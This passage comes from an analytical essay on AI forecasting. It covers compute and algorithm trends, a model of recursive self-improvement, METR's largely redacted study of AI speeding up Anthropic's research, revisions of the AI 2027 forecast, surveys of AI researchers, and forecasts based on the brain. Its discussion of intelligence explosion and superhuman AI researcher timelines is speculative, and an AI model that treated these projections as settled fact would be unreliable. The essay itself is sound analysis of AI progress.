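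This may be too optimistic, because past gains in efficiency depended partly on growth in computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested many individual improvements. Combined with results from other research, they accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Much of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of computation. Such an improvement helps little if a developer cannot train larger models. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so a fixed supply could slow the discovery of better methods, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to compensate.

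The next table shows what these rates would mean for METR's time horizon if spending stopped growing now. Effective compute currently grows about 15-fold a year (5-fold from training compute times 3-fold from algorithms), and the horizon doubles three times a year. Each doubling therefore takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute, and the calculation assumes this will continue. It starts from a horizon of twelve hours, as of February 2026.

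| Source of growth | Effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon reaches a forty-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their recent pace | 15 times | 4 months | 2030 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 3 times | 4.2 times | 7.5 months | 2034 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 12 months | 2038 |
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | 32 months | 2060 |

The assumption is crude, and METR's tasks cover only some kinds of work. Hardware may also not keep improving at 1.4 times a year for decades. Still, in the second row, if spending stopped growing completely, the horizon's doubling time would only return to about the seven months that METR first reported.

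### What a slowdown in the 2030s would mean

A slowdown would make the growth rates of the 2020s a poor guide to the 2030s, when each year might bring fewer new abilities than in the late 2020s. Some recent gains came from steps that developers can't repeat, such as taking a larger share of the world's chips or scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain part of the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. If so, some of that progress would otherwise have come in later years. Forecasters should expect any ability that hasn't arrived by the time spending levels off to take longer than the earlier trend implied.

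AI could keep improving even if spending stopped growing. A trillion dollars a year would still buy a huge number of chips, and each generation of chips does more for the same money. A fall in spending would be more serious. Carlini's example of the space programme shows how an ability can disappear when its funding does, and Google expects its servers to last only about six years. But a trained model is easy to copy and store, and much cheaper to run than to develop, so people would probably keep the AI abilities they already had.

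A slowdown also wouldn't show how far AI can eventually go. About thirty years before Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus mistook the slow progress of chess programs for a limit. If budgets level off and scores rise more slowly by 2035, observers will have learned something about how much progress costs, but they will need a separate argument to say what AI cannot do by 2060.

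## Anthropic in 2026: does AI speed up its own development?

The projections for a world of flat spending assumed that algorithms would keep improving at a fixed rate. But AI systems now help researchers improve them. If that help speeds up progress, and faster progress soon yields systems that help even more, algorithms will improve faster in the next decade than they did in the past one. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its research from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026.

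### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why an explosion need not follow, even if AI can do all the research.

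They start from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency. A simple version of the model is

yearly improvement in A = k × L^a × X^b × C^p × A^q.

*L* is the number of researchers, *X* the computing power for their experiments, *C* the ability of the AI systems that help them, and *k* a constant. Each exponent measures how strongly one factor affects the yearly improvement. If *p* is 0.5, for example, AI that is 1% more able increases the yearly improvement by about 0.5%. Better algorithms also make AI more able, so let *C* grow as A^s.

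If the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, the yearly improvement is proportional to *A*^(*q* + *ps*). For *A* to keep doubling at a steady pace, the yearly improvement must grow in proportion to *A*, so *q* + *ps* must equal 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *q* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, and companies have kept up steady progress only by steadily increasing their research effort. AI research has the extra term *ps*. If it lifts the sum above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, even without more people or chips.

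Suppose *q* is 0.4, and *ps* is 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in the other. The first doubling takes nine months in both cases, which is close to the historical pace, since according to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

| Doubling | Sum of 1.2: time it takes | Total so far | Sum of 0.8: time it takes | Total so far |
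|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 5th | 5 months | 2.9 years | 16 months | 5 years |
| 10th | 2.6 months | 4.3 years | 31 months | 15 years |
| 20th | 20 days | 5.4 years | 10 years | 76 years |

An observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart at first, because the second doubling takes about eight months in one and ten in the other. In the accelerating case, the infinitely many doublings after the twentieth would all fit into just over four months. No real process can do that, so the exponents must eventually fall.

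Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons why AI might not keep speeding up its own development. AI may be able to do only part of the research, leaving people to choose which problems are worth pursuing. Researchers may have plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them, or too little good data. Progress can also accelerate for a while as AI helps build better AI, then slow when one of these limits starts to matter.

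They also tried to estimate the loop's current strength, using the ECI to measure ability. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, 15% per point would compound to a sevenfold rise in research productivity every year, and 9% to a little over threefold. By this rough estimate, the loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

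A loop below the threshold can still make progress faster. AI could double researchers' output, for example, and companies also keep adding people and chips. We therefore can't tell from a measured speed-up which column of the table we are in.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It published the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November.

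The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this, the interviews and other data, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

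The result depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, with only the released models, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Anyone who judges progress by released models is therefore using slightly old evidence.

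The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. With other reasonable choices of data and method, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of these benchmarks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. So far AI mostly assists people. METR heard of "signs of life" in fully autonomous research, but AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

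Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits that this is not ideal. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

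Surveys of Anthropic's staff are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the company's work. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. For example, if half the time a project takes is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its old time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

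METR had reasons to be wary. In its early 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a broader survey that METR published in May 2026, people typically said that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the programmers' mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

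Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Even if the finding is right, twelve months is short compared with the decades in the table, and a shortage in 2029 would be enough to turn an accelerating loop into a fading one.

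### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day it published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his view, publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

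The defence of secrecy is reasonable, but Anthropic had already given the public a more cautious account than the one it kept private. In August it announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

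The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic has promised to treat a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

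### Other explanations

Anthropic may have been catching up. Suppose the best models in the industry normally gain 15 ECI points a year. A company that starts the year five points behind the leader and finishes five points ahead has gained 25 points, 1.7 times the normal amount, while the industry's best score has risen by only 20. The company cannot repeat this every year unless its lead keeps growing. Anthropic's earlier models had lagged on the ECI, so Todd raised the possibility of catch-up in the spring, when Mythos Preview seemed ahead of the trend.

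METR's figures give this explanation some support. The speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with its own earlier models still holds.

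Higher spending could also explain the faster pace. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times as large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that the jump may be temporary if Anthropic used more computing power than its trend would imply. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against spending as the explanation for the whole year. But that finding doesn't cover the computing used for experiments and for running the AI assistants, and Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. If the faster pace depends on such growth, it will slow when that growth slows, as in the column of the table where the loop fades.

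New methods can also speed up progress even if AI doesn't contribute to its own development. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in early 2026 mainly to reasoning models, which people invented. Reasoning models are a less likely cause of what METR measured, because its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes their first year.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the benchmarks imply. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that most work requires. Anthropic tests a narrow ability by having each new model try to speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's overall progress did not come close to matching that. Naam's comparison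 with OpenAI's own research tasks also suggests that real work is improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

Some evidence points the other way. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though this figure is Anthropic's own. METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

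None of these explanations rules out a contribution from AI, and several could be true at once. There is good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic to some extent, but the evidence for how much is far weaker, and there is not yet enough to tell whether the loop sustains itself.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

One group has repeatedly revised its forecasts over this question. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers early in 2027, takes over AI research and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. They relied on METR's time horizons, which they expected to grow ever faster, and on estimates of how much each new generation of AI would speed up research. They presented the scenario as a plausible course of events, and their median dates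 were somewhat later.

In December 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one. The main change was that the group expected less help from AI before it could do all the programming. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

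METR's study was directly relevant to the assumption that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they use it to calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

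| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July to September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July to December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

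The close agreement is less reassuring because the methods share much of their evidence. Most use figures from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of them, and one uses the kind of staff reports that METR distrusts. The full model also gave a later date when Lifland and colleagues added the condition that the speed-up in May had been 1.2. They published quickly and invited corrections.

How much AI speeds up its own development depends on where in METR's range the true figure lies. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24. That would not surprise even Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Redwood had also doubted an earlier, larger claim. In April, its essay *If Mythos actually made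 Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay's full title adds that such a gain would "radically shorten" its forecasts, so it questioned the evidence for the gain but accepted that feedback matters.

The group's record is mixed. In December it moved its forecast to later dates, and the reason for that move now looks mistaken if METR's central estimate is right. But a forecast that moves by more than a year within three months, largely because of one study whose evidence is mostly hidden, could easily move back. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked at the end of 2027.

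### Slowing down on purpose

People can also choose to change the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

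Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, because a company that stopped alone would just lose its lead. Each company can measure its own pace, but its rivals can confirm the figure only with the kind of access METR had, and even METR could not publish most of what it saw. During the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

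A lasting agreement on pace could change a forecast for 2050 far more than a short pause would. If AI progressed at twice its pace in 2024 and 2025, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would bring 48 years of progress at that earlier pace. A two-year halt would reduce that to 44 years, and an agreement that held companies to the earlier pace throughout would reduce it to 24. Nobody could have predicted such an agreement from a chart of benchmark scores.

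## Forecasts that look decades ahead

A forecast that reaches to 2050 needs more than a chart of recent progress. Most forecasters who look that far ahead either ask specialists for their judgement or estimate how much computation human-level AI would take, using the human brain as a guide. Nobody can yet check the main forecasts from either method, but people who used these methods also made smaller predictions, some of which can now be checked.

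### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its central question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give several years, each paired with the probability that such machines will exist by then. In 2016 Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

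| Survey taken | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for every task come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

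The forecast date hardly moved for six years, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in that time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019 with different wording, got 2060. The forecast date then fell by twelve years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Most likely, many researchers judged distant AI by the systems they could see and use.

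A forecaster who made full use of the evidence would be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they would make any foreseeable revision at once. Here all three revisions went the same way, which suggests that researchers were slow to account for what they already knew. But three revisions are not many, and an older survey breaks the pattern. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that respondents surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds that a machine could do most professions as well as a typical person by about 2040 to 2050. That standard was easier to meet than the one in the other surveys, and some of the respondents came from conferences on general AI.

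The surveys also miss many of the people closest to the newest systems. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. In 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), it wrote to 1,634 researchers and about 22% replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The latest answers were 21 months old when they were published, long enough for METR's time horizon to double about five times at a rate of one doubling every four months.

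### What a change of wording does

The dates in the table's last column, for occupations, should be earlier than the dates beside them, for tasks, or at least no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. In the latest survey, however, the date for occupations is 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. Even so, random halves of one profession should not give dates half a century apart for nearly the same event.

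*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, suggests that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read the question that way, although they were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The order of the questions may matter more. People who got the occupation version started by giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named the job they thought would be automated last, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the final question.

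Even with a fixed definition, survey answers depend on whether the question asks for the year when the probability reaches 50% or for the probability by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, about as much as the forecast moved after ChatGPT. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same between rounds, so we can still compare them. The direction of change between rounds is much more trustworthy than the forecast year itself.

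Some researchers think AI already meets looser definitions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

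### Eight tasks from 2016

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, so some of its forecasts can be checked. For each task listed, the table gives the year by which the typical respondent expected a 50% chance that AI could do it. The figures come from Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game of knocking down structures | 2019 | Late: people still won the yearly contest against programs |
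| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Late: general-purpose robots were still slow in demonstrations in 2024 |
| Write short, readable Python programs for simple algorithms | 2024 | About 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Late |
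| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on a paper where the best student scored 90 |
| Find and prove theorems worthy of top journals, routinely and without help | 2059 | Partly, in 2026 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Pluribus played a series of set matches but never entered the tournament, and DeepSeek's figure is self-reported. OpenAI's model proved hundreds of new results in 2026, but OpenAI chose the problems, and the survey question required the system to find its own theorems.

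Of the six tasks with dates up to 2026, three came early and three late, which is what we should expect if a well-calibrated group gave each task a 50% chance of being done by its date. But the errors are not random, since all three early tasks involve only cards or text, while two of the late ones need a robot and the third depends on predicting how objects fall. The researchers evidently underestimated the difference between physical and written work, which Moravec had pointed out in 1988.

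The forecasts for the two mathematical tasks are harder to interpret. Until 2050 has passed, the only error that can show up in a forecast of that date is that AI did the task sooner. The survey's date of 2049 for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, for instance, may turn out to be about right. Counting only the tasks that AI did earlier than forecast would therefore make the experts look more pessimistic than they were. Still, an error of 25 years on the Putnam is very large for a forecast made nine years before the event. In 2016 no program could write proofs of that kind from a problem in ordinary English, so respondents had no trend to work from. Forecasters had a similar problem five years later with the MATH benchmark, where scores were near zero.

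### Hanson's question about the past

For his 2012 estimate, Robin Hanson asked about a dozen experienced AI researchers about progress over the past twenty years rather than about the future. They typically said that their own subfield had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in that time, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take between 200 years (20 / 0.10) and 400 years (20 / 0.05), which Erdil summarizes as a "century or longer".

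Researchers know the history of their own subfield better than its future, so asking them how far it has come has some appeal. But to say that it has covered 10% of the distance, they also need to know the remaining 90%, which includes problems no one has encountered yet.

The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. If the field had covered 10%, it had 180 years of work left at the old pace. Suppose that the pace instead doubled every ten years from 2012. Then the field would finish the work after *t* years, where

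(10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1) = 180,

which gives about 38 years, or 2050. Starting from 5% gives 2060. So the answer drops from centuries to decades without any change in what the experts said about the past twenty years. In the same year as Hanson's report, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced much of the field to change methods. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of respondents' careers, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first.

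### A panel that answers every month

A newer project questions the same people repeatedly, which at least allows quick checks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition leaves out robots, whereas AI Impacts' "every task" includes them.

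The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year is 2047.

The experts' forecast implies an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, because the even odds for that year apply only within the 80% (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and that agreement could come well after the system arrives. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded a published result in 2025 after readers objected that it had presented forecasts of the panel's opinions as probabilities of events.

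The panel's shorter-term forecasts are hard to reconcile. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the same experts gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Either they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

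Superforecasters said 2028 and the general public said 2037. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that the experts had expected by December had happened by 8 May.

### From the brain to a date

Forecasts based on the brain start with an estimate of its computing power. In *Mind Children*, Moravec put this at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ operations per second and extended the trend in hardware prices to predict human-level AI in 2029. Many people at the time thought that date was absurdly early, but it no longer looks that way.

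Both men largely assumed that the software would come once the hardware was there. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate what producing that software would take. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation someone could afford in each year.

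Cotra first estimated how much computation the system would need to run. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, though his range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra used about 10¹⁶, assuming that artificial networks are somewhat less efficient than brains.

Training is much harder to estimate, so she used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. For a network of the brain's computing power,

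training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of seconds per example depends on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. That takes a moment when predicting the next word, but might take years when running a company. Cotra called this period the horizon (a different measure from METR's) and used three ranges, each a thousand times as long as the one before.

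| Anchor | Basis | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ FLOP, before she raised it to allow for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | Roughly 10³² FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | About 1,000 times as much | 30% |
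| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | About a million times as much | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback once a generation | Roughly 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | Roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that none of these would be enough.

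To estimate when anyone could afford this, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US economic output. The table below shows a simplified version of the calculation, in which both halvings take two and a half years and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020.

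| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Size of run (FLOP) | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 9 × 10³⁵ |

In this version, a developer can afford to train the short-horizon network in about 2037 and the medium-horizon one in about 2047. Cotra treated each anchor as a wide range of possibilities and took a weighted average, which gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

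### The input that failed

Cotra's forecast of raw computation has held up well so far. Her assumptions give a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Her figure for algorithms was much too low if later measurements are right. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which gives a gain of about 180 times over five years, compared with four times in the table. If we change only the halving time in the simplified version to eight months, developers can afford the medium-horizon network in about 2034 instead of 2047. The best published figure in 2020, from image recognition, was sixteen months, so she had some warning that progress could be faster.

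Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded that much of that gain depended on growth in computation. If so, the correction may be too large. Cotra had also assumed that training data could grow more slowly than model size. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a network of the size she assumed would need more examples than she allowed for, which makes the forecast date later.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She did so partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative, and that much of this research gives quick feedback. Language models had also become useful to programmers sooner than she expected. In November 2023 she, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures forecasts, discussed how long it would take until AI could do nearly all remote jobs. Her median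 was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was four and Erdil's was 40. All three knew the same evidence well, which supports Sarma and colleagues' observation that forecasters still disagree widely when they share data and definitions.

### Is the brain the wrong place to start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computation a machine needs depends on what its designers know, and he did not think anyone could plot the growth of that knowledge as a smooth curve. He expected AI to arrive sooner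 than Cotra's median, by some method her model did not describe.

He also mentioned an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away, and Moravec and Kurzweil had predicted 22 and 30. This pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks sensible, though it doesn't show that Cotra did.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model is better for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if training needed no more computation than evolution used, and computation kept getting cheaper, it would be surprising for transformative AI to take much longer than this century. This claim is more modest, and it is useful against Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries. But it still depends on the trends lasting for decades and on researchers finding a method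 no worse than evolution's.

Later events support part of Yudkowsky's criticism, because Cotra predicted the hardware correctly but was wrong about algorithms, which depend on what researchers discover. But his comparison with watts goes too far, because more computation has reliably lowered the loss of language models, whereas more electricity does not make a given network learn better. Cotra's forecast also changed faster in response to evidence than the survey forecasts did. By the summer of 2022 her median was about 2040, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer still said 2059. This comparison is only approximate because her target was less demanding than theirs.

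### Erdil's shorter calculation

Erdil reduced the argument from the brain to a few lines in 2025. He listed what should be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a person can:

- a running speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second;
- 10²⁴ FLOP of training, since 30 years is about a billion seconds;
- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

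Developers already had the first three for most tasks, he wrote, so they lacked only the algorithm. He argued that it can't be very long, because the human genome contains it and holds less than 100 megabytes of relevant information by his estimate. He also argued that finding it should take well under 10⁴⁵ FLOP, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much useful computation evolution can have done.

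He put the computation that people had already spent on AI at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP and expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Suppose that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^s, the amount spent so far, and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase covers three orders of magnitude, so

chance of success by 2030 = 3 / (45 − s).

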